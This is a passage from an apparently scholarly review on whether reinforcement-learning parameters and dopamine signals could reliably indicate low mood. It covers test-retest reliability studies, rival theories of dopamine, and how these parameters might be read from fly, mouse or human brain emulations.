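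The effects also depend on dose. *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans* tested the antidepressant citalopram in 11 rats. A low dose raised the learning rate for rewards. A dose ten times higher lowered that rate and raised sensitivity to outcomes, though the evidence for both of the higher dose's effects was weaker.

Despite these results, the parameters may still be useful as signs of mood. Both drug experiments used single doses in rats that had not been through chronic stress, so there was no low mood to relieve. Wilkinson and colleagues note that in stressed rodents, conventional antidepressants restore sensitivity to reward only after repeated treatment. A better test, which none of these rodent studies ran, would be to stress the animals, treat them for several weeks and fit the model at each stage.

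### Why the results disagree

Robinson and Chase suggest that choice consistency explains much of the disagreement. In their view, anhedonia may mainly make choices more erratic, which hides other differences and can look like low reward sensitivity. They also point out that the causation can run the other way. Someone who isn't interested in either option has little reason to prefer one, so they choose almost at random and the fitted β is low.

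The studies of anhedonia can't settle this, because none of the following models estimated ρ and β separately.

| Study | ρ in the model? | β in the model? | What went with more anhedonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huys and colleagues | Yes | No | Lower ρ |
| Brown and colleagues | Yes | No | Higher ρ and lower α, among depressed people only |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Yes | No | No difference |
| *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* | No | Yes | Lower β, before correction for multiple tests |
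| Duda and colleagues (ordinary learning model) | No | Yes | No difference |

Either parameter can substitute for the other, so the lower ρ in the first row and the lower β in the fourth could be the same effect under different names. But this cannot reconcile all five results. Brown and colleagues found a higher ρ, which would correspond to more consistent choice in anhedonic people. In one analysis, Duda and colleagues also found that people with more anhedonia were less likely to abandon a deck that had just paid out, which does not suggest erratic choice.

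Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Robinson and Chase's summary of the literature lists slower learning from rewards under "reduced reward sensitivity", with seven studies for it and four against. Other researchers would call slower learning a change in α.

Differences between the tasks could also matter. In the cartoon-mouth task the odds never change and nobody loses money, so a lasting preference for one answer can develop. In the tasks with three options or three decks the odds keep changing, so participants have to keep learning to do well. People adjust their learning rate to how quickly the odds change, so a fitted α depends partly on the task. The rewards were also mostly small sums of money, points or pictures, and someone who no longer enjoys seeing friends may still respond normally to these.

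Finally, the studies recruited from different populations. Brown and colleagues found their link only among people with diagnosed depression, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues and Duda and colleagues recruited from the general public online. Anhedonia in severe depression may have a different cause from a high questionnaire score in someone otherwise well. Most of the studies also compared different people at a single time, which could miss a parameter that varies widely between healthy people but falls in each of them when they become depressed. Brown and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing some of their depressed participants before and after therapy.

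## How far better access would cure the faults of fitted parameters

The links between fitted parameters and depression are weak and conflicting. Researchers may be estimating the right quantities badly, in which case reading them directly from an emulation would help. Or the quantities may not be stable features of a brain at all, and then an exact reading would be little more use than a rough one. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, set out four tests that help to separate these possibilities:

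- Recovery. Researchers simulate choices from known parameter values, fit the model to those choices and check whether they get the same values back.
- Stability on retest. A person who repeats the task later should get a similar value.
- Agreement across tasks. If two tasks both yield a "learning rate", people with a high value in one should tend to have a high value in the other.
- Relation to symptoms. The value should differ between people with more and fewer symptoms.

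They gave five tasks and a set of questionnaires to 548 adults in the UK, 115 of whom repeated the tasks two weeks later. In the bandit task, participants chose among four doors whose chances of a win and a loss drifted separately. In the effort task, they decided whether points were worth the mental work of sorting digits. Two more tasks involved gambles and slot machines. The reward-bias task was a version of the cartoon-mouth task with moving dots in place of faces.

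### Recovery from simulated choices

Most parameters passed this test, with correlations above 0.75 between the true and recovered values. The clear exception was reward sensitivity in the reward-bias task, at about 0.46. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so these estimates captured only about a fifth of the differences in reward sensitivity. This is a problem because Huys and colleagues based their evidence that anhedonia lowers ρ on the original version of the task. The new version had only 100 trials, and only 40 of them could bring a reward.

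Researchers can recover the value of rewards much better by asking about it more directly. Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, asked 72 healthy volunteers to rate rewards, such as a chocolate cookie, as well as efforts and punishments. The volunteers also chose between pairs of items and decided whether particular rewards were worth particular costs. In simulations of these tasks, estimates of the average value of rewards had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was only 0.04 for one of the parameters for how strictly choices follow values, because of the trade-off between ρ and β.

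Jaffré and colleagues also repeated the simulation without any noise. Recovery of the average values improved, but recovery of how much each person's values varied between items remained modest. Some of the uncertainty in a model's estimates therefore comes from the questions in the task, and would remain even if people answered with perfect consistency.

Good recovery is only a minimum requirement, because simulated learners follow the model exactly and real people may not.

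### Stability on retest

Pike and colleagues found an average retest reliability of 0.43 when they fitted the two sessions separately, and 0.64 when they fitted them together in a model that allowed for the uncertainty of each estimate. (A reliability of 1 means perfect stability, and 0 means that the first value does not help predict the second.) Three of the four parameters in the reward-bias task had a reliability of zero with either method. This may be partly because the researchers had told participants which machine paid out more often, so there was little to learn.

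Four other groups have tested learning parameters repeatedly in adults:

- Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, gave healthy volunteers a similar task with four options.
- Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, used one task with fixed odds and another in which the better option sometimes switched.
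- Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, built a game about finding the right medicine for a virus. They analysed 9,729 runs of 150 choices each.
- Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, had participants learn which robots to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone.

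The last column of the table covers both reward sensitivity and choice consistency, because of the same trade-off.

| Study | People | Time between sessions | Reliability of learning rate from rewards | Reliability of reward sensitivity or choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | 50 | 2 weeks | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Schaaf and colleagues, fixed odds | 69 | 5 weeks | 0.22 | 0.41 |
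| Schaaf and colleagues, switching odds | 47 | 5 weeks | About 0 | 0.61 |
| Neuser and colleagues | 384 | At least 2 hours, for up to 31 runs | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Zorowitz and colleagues, first version | 103 | 3 to 28 days | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Zorowitz and colleagues, redesigned version | 110 | 3 to 14 days | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different measures of reliability. The figures for the robot task may also be too high, because Zorowitz and colleagues fitted the sessions together. Mkrtchian and colleagues warn that individual estimates from a joint fit can look more stable than they are.

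Even fairly reliable parameters may reveal little about an individual. Mkrtchian and colleagues used each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices in the second. On average, the model gave a 42% probability to the option the person chose, compared with 25% for guessing. These predictions were better than those based on another participant's parameters, but not significantly better than those based on the group average.

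A parameter can also be reliable even when its values change between sessions. In the first version of the robot task, sensitivity to both reward and punishment nearly tripled between the first session and the second, three days later. The reliability was still at least 0.90, because it measures whether people keep the same rank order, and nearly everybody's sensitivity had risen. Their reported mood and anxiety had hardly changed. Zorowitz and colleagues think participants had found a shortcut. The robots came in balanced sets, so anyone who had worked out the right response to one could deduce the response to another. The redesigned version used more robots in less predictable groups, which reduced the effects of practice but did not eliminate them.

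Practice may also make estimates steadier. In the virus game, reliability improved until about the seventh run. *Reward-specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* reports a similar pattern in young people tested about every nine months. The parameters' retest correlations were 0.11 to 0.48 over the first three sessions and higher over the last two.

A measure of mood can have low reliability without being faulty, since moods change. The happiness ratings that players of the virus game gave before each run had a reliability of 0.40, similar to that of the parameters. Pike and colleagues point out that a parameter meant to track daily mood should vary from day to day, but it should vary in step with mood. The evidence that parameters do so is thin. Schaaf and colleagues found that people learned faster from losses when stressed and more slowly when happy, but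 only in the task with fixed odds. Mood had no significant effect on learning from gains in either task.

### Agreement across tasks

Parameters with similar roles rarely correlated across tasks in the study by Pike and colleagues. The strongest correlation, between parameters resembling choice consistency in the bandit and slot-machine tasks, was 0.23 (ignoring its sign, which depends on how each model defines the parameter). Allowing for measurement noise raised it to only 0.35. Grouping all the parameters by task fitted the retest data at least as well as grouping them by what they supposedly measure, though neither grouping fitted well. The learning rates were unrelated, but the study is a weak test of whether people have a general learning rate, because only two tasks yielded learning rates and one of them, the reward-bias task, was unreliable.

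For *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in a single session. The average learning rate from gains was 0.22 in a task about which flower each butterfly preferred, 0.77 in a task where gold coins moved between two boxes without warning, and 0.07 in a task where the feedback was always accurate. The values varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

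The fastest learners in one task were also not reliably the fastest in the others. For gains, learning rates in the butterfly task had a weak positive relation to those in each of the other tasks, but there was no relation between the coin task and the accurate-feedback task. For losses, the relation between those two tasks was slightly negative, though not significantly so. Choice consistency agreed somewhat better across tasks, but not between every pair.

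A plausible explanation for the result for losses is that people may adjust how they learn to what each task requires. In the coin task, even the correct box was empty a quarter of the time, so it made sense to ignore a single miss. In the accurate-feedback task, a miss always meant the answer was wrong, so it made sense to respond at once. Fast learning from losses went with better performance in the accurate-feedback task and worse performance in the coin task.

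Eckstein and colleagues checked whether noisy estimates could explain the poor agreement. They simulated learners who used the same parameters in all three tasks, then fitted the same models to the simulated choices. Each parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks. In real people, agreement was significantly weaker than in the simulation for all but two of the comparisons, so the poor agreement seems to be mostly real.

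### Relation to symptoms

Pike and colleagues found few links between parameters and symptoms, all of them weak. People with more anxiety and low mood had slightly lower reward sensitivity in the effort task (r = −0.10), as did people with less motivation and interest in the reward-bias task (r = −0.10). These symptom scores combined items from several questionnaires, and neither link was significant when the researchers used a single standard questionnaire. People with more depression tended to learn faster from punishment, as Pike and Robinson's earlier analysis would predict, but this correlation was not significant (r = 0.07). When the researchers compared every parameter with every symptom score, no link survived correction for multiple tests.

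They recruited from the general public, so most participants had mild symptoms or none, which tends to weaken correlations. The results might be stronger in patients.

### Faults that access could remove

Measurement noise makes a correlation look weaker than it really is. Researchers can estimate the true correlation with a standard correction for unreliability:

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability of parameter × reliability of mood measure)

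Suppose a fitted parameter with a reliability of 0.50 has a correlation of 0.20 with a mood questionnaire whose reliability is 0.80. The true correlation is then about 0.20 / √(0.50 × 0.80), or 0.32. An exact reading of the parameter would raise the observed correlation only to about 0.20 / √0.50, or 0.28, because the questionnaire would still have its own measurement error.

This is an improvement, but still not enough to judge how an individual feels. If the true correlation is 0.32 and both quantities follow a bell curve, someone with below-average reward sensitivity would have below-average mood about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

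The correction increases the uncertainty as well as the correlation. In the reward-bias task, the observed correlation between reward sensitivity and low motivation is −0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Correcting for the poor recovery of reward sensitivity gives a true correlation of about −0.22, with an interval from −0.41 to −0.03. When Pike and colleagues estimated this link within the model itself, which also allows for noise, it was close to zero and very uncertain. Noise could be obscuring a useful link in these data, but we have no good evidence that it is.

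Collecting more data also reduces noise. If a parameter stays constant and only the estimation errors vary, doubling the number of trials raises a reliability of 0.50 to 0.67, and ten times as many trials raise it to 0.91. But people get tired, and they may change how they approach the task. Researchers could avoid both problems with an emulation by restoring it to the same saved state before each repetition. The emulation would still go through the task each time, which is an ethical problem if the task is unpleasant and the emulation can suffer.

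Internal access could also resolve the trade-off between ρ and β, as long as the brain implements the two separately.

But noise accounts for only part of the instability between sessions. Schaaf and colleagues simulated learners whose parameters never changed and tested them twice on the task with fixed odds. The learning rate from losses had a retest correlation of 0.86 in these learners and 0.21 in real people. Dividing 0.21 by 0.86 suggests that people's true learning rates in the two sessions correlated at only about 0.24. If the model describes people correctly, even a perfect reading of the learning rate would have been almost as unstable as the fitted value.

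The fitted model may not describe participants correctly. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that some participants stop learning partway through a task and stick with one option. No single learning rate describes such a session. Someone with access to an emulation's internals might be able to see when it stopped learning, but could not measure a constant learning rate for the whole session.

### Faults that access would only reveal

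An accurate emulation should adjust its learning to the task, as the original brain does. If its learning rate is 0.77 in one task and 0.07 in another, both readings may be correct, and the emulation has no single learning rate. The people running it would have to compare readings taken during the same task, preferably from the same emulation at different times. Otherwise a fall in the learning rate might only mean that the emulation's surroundings had become more predictable.

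Even comparable measurements could mislead a keeper if the emulation changed its strategy between them. A keeper who relied on the fitted sensitivities from the robot task, for example, might conclude that participants valued points nearly three times as much in the second session as in the first. Someone who could inspect the underlying processes might see that the participants had begun to deduce the answers. Such access would prevent a mistake about mood only if the observer looked beyond the sensitivity parameter.

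A single parameter may also combine several processes. Eckstein and colleagues found that the learning rate from gains in the butterfly task was related to measures of working memory in the accurate-feedback task. This learning rate may reflect both how well people keep recent outcomes in mind and how quickly they form lasting habits. An emulation might have one mechanism for holding recent outcomes and another for slowly changing its synapses, with nothing that corresponds to the fitted learning rate.

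An observer could measure both mechanisms, and the two measurements might be more informative than the fitted parameter. But the studies of depressed people are about the fitted parameter, and do not show which mechanism, if either, changes with mood. Researchers would need new evidence linking each measurement to mood before using it as a sign of distress.

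## Where the parameters would lie in a brain

A brain emulation would contain simulated neurons, synapses and chemicals, but no variable labelled "learning rate". To read a parameter, researchers would first have to decide which physical quantity corresponds to it. Most candidates involve dopamine neurons in the midbrain, especially those in the ventral tegmental area (VTA). These neurons release dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the prefrontal cortex.

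### Prediction error

The prediction error (δ) has the best-supported candidate, the brief change in dopamine neurons' firing after an event. In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, these neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light or sound reliably came before the juice, the burst moved to that cue, and the juice itself caused little response. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dipped below its usual rate. Temporal-difference learning, the standard theory, explains all three responses. It calculates an error at every moment, so an unexpected cue that predicts juice itself produces a positive error.

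Dopamine neurons, however, have less room to signal negative errors than positive ones. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, point out that these neurons have a very low baseline rate. A neuron that normally fires five times a second can speed up a great deal, but it can slow down by only five spikes a second. A readout that converted spikes directly into errors would therefore underestimate disappointments.

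Researchers might also be able to use an emulation to check how the error arises. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes unpublished mouse data suggesting that VTA dopamine neurons calculate the error from the input of one type of striatal neuron.

### Gain and learning rate

A prediction error changes what an animal has learned through a series of steps. The error changes how many spikes the dopamine neurons fire, each spike releases some dopamine, receptors on other neurons respond to it, and that response changes the strength of recently active synapses. If each step is roughly proportional to the one before, then

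αg = (spikes per unit of error) × (dopamine per spike) × (receptor response per unit of dopamine) × (synaptic change per unit of response)

The first three factors are all candidates for the prediction-error gain (g), and the last is the natural candidate for the learning rate (α). Researchers can infer only the product of these factors from behaviour, but they could measure each one separately in an emulation.

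Researchers would need all of these factors, because one can compensate for another. If dopamine release halves and the receptors become twice as responsive, learning stays the same. Something like this may happen in depression. In *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors*, Mahmud and Efremov (2026) review brain scans showing that depressed people with marked anhedonia had less of the transporter that clears dopamine away, and suggest that the brain was compensating for low dopamine. A readout of release alone would miss such an adjustment.

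The gain also changes with the rewards on offer. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* discusses an experiment in which monkeys saw one of three pictures, each followed half the time by a particular amount of juice. The largest amount was ten times the smallest, but the dopamine responses were about equal. The paper proposes that dopamine carries a scaled error:

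(r − m) / s

where m is the average reward and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how much rewards vary. When a reward comes half the time, m and s both equal half its size, so its arrival produces a scaled error of 1 whether it is large or small. The gain, 1/s, is therefore ten times lower for the largest reward than for the smallest. People adapt in a similar way, according to *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, and learn faster when rewards vary less. A keeper who gave an emulation more varied rewards could thus lower its gain without affecting its mood.

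Hormones can have a similar effect. Mahmud and Efremov report that in female rodents, a rise in estradiol reduces the dopamine transporter in the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine then lingers longer, which strengthens the prediction-error signal.

The learning rate is at least as sensitive to circumstances. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. Mice took an average of 94 trials to learn this when trials were about a minute apart and about nine when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups needed roughly an hour and a half of training. Learning per reward rose in proportion to the time between rewards for intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes. It rose further at an hour, but less than proportionally.

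Mice that had six trials a day at one-minute intervals still learned slowly, so the effect did not come simply from having fewer trials a day. An emulation that received sugar ten times as often could therefore seem to have a tenth of its former learning rate.

The learning rate may not be constant even within one task. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* fits six learning models to monkeys' dopamine responses instead of their choices. The best-fitting model had a learning rate that changed from trial to trial according to past errors, plus a term for novelty. Fitting models to dopamine responses is close to what a readout would do, and it produced a series of learning rates for each animal.

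### Reward sensitivity

Reward sensitivity (ρ) acts before the brain calculates the error, so its counterpart should lie upstream of the dopamine neurons. Mahmud and Efremov list excitatory inputs to these neurons from the prefrontal cortex, the lateral habenula and several parts of the brainstem, and inhibitory inputs from the hypothalamus, the ventral pallidum and other regions. Some of these inputs convey expectations, or information about punishment or hunger, and none is known to convey only the value of a reward.

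It would be simpler to infer ρ from the dopamine neurons themselves, but their firing mixes it with g. Suppose an option pays out with probability p, and the learner has settled on an expectation of ρp. The dopamine response to each outcome is then

gδ = gρ(r − p)

If p is 0.75 and g and ρ are both 1, a win produces a response of 0.25 and a miss produces one of −0.75. Halving g or ρ halves both responses. So although g and ρ have different effects on choices, they have the same effect on dopamine once learning has settled.

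A fall in ρ and a fall in g do affect dopamine differently just after the change. Consider a reward that always comes and that the learner values at 1. If ρ suddenly halves, the reward is worth only 0.5, and dopamine dips when the reward arrives. If g halves instead, the prediction error stays at zero and dopamine does not dip. The dip fades as the expectation adjusts, and with a learning rate of 0.2, about nine tenths of it has gone after ten rewards. If low mood developed over weeks, the dip might never be large enough to notice, and researchers would then have to measure the upstream signals directly.

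### Many neurons, many gains

The equations so far treat the dopamine neurons as a single unit. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested whether they behave like one, using recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If all the neurons shared one expectation, they should all switch from dips in firing to bursts at the same amount.

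Some neurons switched from firing below their baseline rate to firing above it between the two smallest amounts, and others between the two largest. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Each neuron's switching point in one half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half (r = 0.58), so noise does not explain the differences. The same mixture appeared within a single mouse.

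Unequal gains on positive and negative errors can produce this diversity. For a reward worth 1 that comes half the time, a neuron with g₊ three times g₋ settles on an expectation of 0.75, and one with the reverse settles on 0.25. A population of such neurons can represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average, so researchers call this distributional coding. Dabney and colleagues measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed above and below its switching point. On average the two slopes were nearly equal, with the slope for positive errors making up 0.48 of their sum, but individual neurons differed reliably. Those that responded more steeply to positive errors also had higher switching points, as the theory predicts.

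A brain therefore has a distribution of gains. A readout from a few neurons could make an emulation look optimistic or pessimistic by chance, and an average over all the neurons could hide a change in the spread. Mahmud and Efremov note proposals that depression disrupts distributional coding and call for tests on animals before and after stress.

The time window matters too. Dabney and colleagues ignored the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when every reward size caused a burst. Neir Eshel and colleagues, who first published the recordings, concluded that dopamine neurons share a common response function. So two readouts of the same neurons could disagree because they sampled different moments.

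The diversity extends beyond the VTA. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* reports that dopamine signals are biased differently in different parts of the striatum. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports consistent differences in learning rate between individual neurons in monkeys.

### Rival accounts of dopamine

Some researchers doubt that dopamine carries prediction errors at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn backwards. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal works out what tends to come before it. Dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. To predict the future, the animal converts this backward association into a forward one using Bayes' rule:

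P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

For example, if a tone comes before every reward but is ten times as common as the reward, the backward association is 100% and the forward one is 10%.

Jeong and colleagues compared the theories in eleven tests. In the simplest, mice that had never tasted sucrose received drops of it at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should be largest at first and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sucrose in that setting. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to be slowly coming to like it. In another test, the experimenters stopped giving sucrose after a tone. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone still caused a dopamine response long afterwards.

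Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defend the standard theory in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards had no cue, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When the extra rewards had a different cue, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The original cue came before a smaller share of rewards in both cases, so the backward-learning model wrongly predicts a weaker response in both. Temporal-difference learning can explain the results if the model also represents the time between trials. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine signals prediction errors relative to the animal's beliefs about the task. If so, researchers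 would need to know those beliefs to interpret a dopamine burst in an emulation.

Two experiments from 2026 favour backward learning. This theory predicts the rule that Burke and colleagues found, because the animal updates its backward associations only when a reward arrives, and each update has to count for more when rewards are rare. A temporal-difference model with the same rule added by hand came fairly close, but still took longer to learn when trials were far apart.

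In the other study, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that either of two tones might bring sucrose, then stopped rewarding the first tone. Mice that then heard only this tone quickly relearned its link to sucrose when it was rewarded again. Mice that continued to get sucrose after the second tone relearned the first as slowly as if it were new. Rewards that came without the first tone seemed to have erased the memory of its link to sucrose. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during those rewards, the memory survived.

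The dispute is unresolved. Both 2026 experiments come from the laboratory that proposed backward learning, and the defence by Qian and colleagues comes partly from the laboratory that made the recordings Dabney and colleagues used. Tests by researchers with no stake in either theory would help resolve it.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose a third role, in which dopamine sets how much an animal learns from each trial while the error comes from elsewhere. They trained nine mice to expect sweetened water after a tone. Mice with larger dopamine responses to early rewards were slower to collect the water at the end of training (r = 0.81). This is hard to explain if larger responses mean larger errors and so more learning.

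They then used stimulation to roughly double the dopamine response to reward in two further groups of mice. One group received it only on trials when they had licked before the water came, and the other only on trials when they had not. The first group licked early less often than the second, the opposite of what would happen if dopamine reinforced whatever the animal had just done. The researchers' model predicts this result, because trials with early licking tend to go slightly worse than expected, and extra dopamine makes the mouse learn more from them. The groups had only five and six mice. Much stronger stimulation reversed the effect, so earlier experiments that used strong stimulation may not show what natural dopamine bursts do.

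If one of these rivals is right, a readout that assumes prediction errors would mislabel what it measures. Suppose a keeper gives an emulated mouse random drops of sucrose and sees the dopamine response grow. The growth would appear in the readout as rising gain or reward sensitivity, and the keeper might conclude that the mouse was recovering from anhedonia. On the backward-learning account, the mouse is only gaining experience of sucrose, and any emulation new to sucrose would look anhedonic at first. The readout would also indicate that a mouse still expected a reward after it had stopped acting as if it did.

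If Coddington and colleagues are right, the readout would confuse α with δ. A weak response to reward would look like low gain or low reward sensitivity, even though the mice with the weakest early responses later learned the task best. Knowing exactly how synapses change would not settle which account is correct. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* develops detailed rules for the synapses between the cortex and the striatum that are compatible with several interpretations of dopamine.

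### Dopamine in stressed rodents

Mahmud and Efremov's review shows that stress does not change these signals in a consistent direction, although it should if they track low mood. Two common procedures, unpredictable mild stress and social defeat, have nearly opposite effects. In social defeat, an aggressive mouse repeatedly attacks the test animal. Researchers call defeated mice "susceptible" if they later avoid other mice and "resilient" if they do not.

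| Stress | Dopamine neurons | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Social defeat, susceptible mice | VTA to nucleus accumbens | Faster firing and more bursts |
| Social defeat, susceptible mice | VTA to prefrontal cortex | Slower firing |
| Unpredictable mild stress | VTA as a whole | Fewer neurons active |

Mahmud and Efremov suggest that defeat calls for constant vigilance, whereas mild but inescapable stress wears the animal down. This is plausible, but results also vary between experiments on the same kind of stress. In one, mild stress slowed only the neurons that project to the prefrontal cortex. In another, there were signs of heightened dopamine function in the nucleus accumbens.

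More abnormal firing also does not always mean worse behaviour. When researchers made the overactive neurons of susceptible mice fire even faster, the animals improved, apparently because the neurons stabilised themselves in response. A keeper who treated fast firing as a sign of distress would have thought these mice were getting worse.

Dopamine activity can also diverge from fitted reward sensitivity. The review cites an experiment in which mild stress reduced the activity of VTA dopamine neurons by about 75% in females and 50% in males. Verharen and colleagues found that similar stress lowered the hedonia parameter only in males. The two experiments used different animals, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to expect the two measures to agree.

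Most of these experiments measured background firing, bursts or the number of active neurons, not the gain, which is how steeply firing changes with the size of the error. To measure the gain, researchers would have to give animals rewards of varying size and predictability before and after stress.

### Brain imaging in depressed people

Studies of depressed people come closer to measuring the gain, though less directly. In *Impaired reward prediction error encoding and striatal-midbrain connectivity in depression*, Kumar, Goer and colleagues (2018) scanned 25 unmedicated people with depression and 26 healthy people. Participants chose between pairs of symbols, and in some pairs one symbol won $10 on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. The researchers used a learning model to calculate the prediction error on each trial, then estimated how strongly activity in several brain regions rose and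 fell with it.

This relationship was weaker in the right striatum of the depressed group, by 0.77 standard deviations. A randomly chosen patient would have a weaker signal than a randomly chosen healthy person about 71% of the time, although with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 83%. The difference is still larger than any Pike and Robinson found in a fitted parameter.

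The groups did not differ in the left striatum, or in the VTA, where the dopamine neurons are. The connection between the VTA and the right striatum seemed weaker in depressed people, so the signal may be lost between the two. Brain imaging cannot confirm this, because it measures blood oxygen and cannot isolate dopamine. The weaker signal could reflect a lower ρ as easily as a lower g, since dopamine responses depend on their product.

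The model used the same learning rate for everyone, 0.3 for rewards. If depressed people learned at a different rate, its errors would match their brain activity less well, and their signal would look weaker than it was. Kumar and colleagues ran extra analyses to check for this problem.

The signal in the right striatum did not correlate with anhedonia among the patients. It was weaker in those with more severe depression (r = −0.43) and, among the 18 with complete records, in those who had been through more depressive episodes (r = −0.59). Neither correlation would remain significant after correction for the ten correlations the researchers tested. If the link to past episodes is real, the signal may partly reflect a history of depression rather than present mood. Mahmud and Efremov cite evidence that weak responses to reward can persist after recovery, which would be a serious fault in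 a measure of current distress.

Most studies find that the striatum responds less to reward in depression. *Characterizing anhedonia* (Borsini, Wallis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 59 imaging papers and found this pattern in most of the ones that studied receiving rewards. The exceptions include an experiment that found a stronger response in people with treatment-resistant depression and another that found no difference. In three experiments the response faded unusually fast, so a single brief reading might have missed the problem. Some researchers have also found intact prediction-error signals in depressed people.

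### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is the animal closest to being emulated, and its learning system differs from a mammal's. Its main learning centre is the mushroom body, which has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each odour activates a small fraction of them. The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance.

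Dopamine neurons divide the mushroom body into about 15 compartments. One cluster of these neurons responds mainly to rewards such as sugar, and another mainly to punishments such as electric shock. When dopamine reaches a compartment while the Kenyon cells that respond to an odour are active, it usually weakens their connections to the output neurons there. The dopamine released by sugar weakens connections to output neurons that promote avoidance, so the fly approaches the odour next time.

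Some of the parameters have fairly clear candidates here. The learning rate would be how much a given amount of dopamine weakens a synapse. Some compartments form a memory after one brief pairing and others need several, so a fly has many learning rates. Reward sensitivity might correspond to how strongly the reward neurons respond to a fixed amount of sugar. Hunger also affects this system, since a hungry fly will act on a memory of food that a well-fed fly ignores.

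Prediction error is harder to locate. A mammal's dopamine neurons typically fire more after good surprises and less after bad ones, whereas the fly has largely separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. Some output neurons feed back to the dopamine neurons, which could let expectations affect their firing, but researchers have not settled whether the fly calculates a full prediction error. If it does not, a fly emulation would have nothing that corresponds to δ or g, even if researchers could read its learning rates and its response to sugar.

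## What present brain emulations contain and lack

Existing models of whole brains contain neurons and wiring, but almost none of the mechanisms by which animals learn from reward. A learning rate or prediction-error gain is either missing from these models or set by their developers.

### From fly to human

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on a scale from "pure simulation" to "minimal brain emulation". For plasticity, the scale runs from synapses that never change to full plasticity, in which connections can also grow and disappear. For neuromodulation, it runs from none, through a single chemical such as dopamine, to several systems that interact and feed back on one another. They scored published models on ten dimensions and found that no model did well on all of them and that some dimensions were missing from every model. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists plasticity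 and modulatory systems such as hormones among the components that any viable emulation needs, and notes that no existing model has all the components listed.

The gap between species is also large.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest wiring map at the level of synapses | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain and nerve cord |
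| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

The two mammalian maps, the largest as of September 2025, both come from the cortex, so neither includes the midbrain's dopamine neurons or the striatum. Researchers at Fudan University ran the human-scale model in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors, and simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show single neurons. The model has as many neurons as a human brain but not any particular person's wiring, so it could not reveal the scanned researcher's mood.

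### How the fly models work

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the model that several later fly projects use. It has 127,400 neurons with identical properties. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts and leaks back towards that level after any disturbance. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and resets. Each spike changes the input to every neuron downstream by

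sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The number of synapses comes from a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. Researchers make one by slicing the brain thinly, imaging the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron through them. The sign is positive for excitatory neurons and negative for inhibitory ones, and software predicts it from the same images. The 0.275 is an assumed strength, the same for all of the roughly 50 million synapses.

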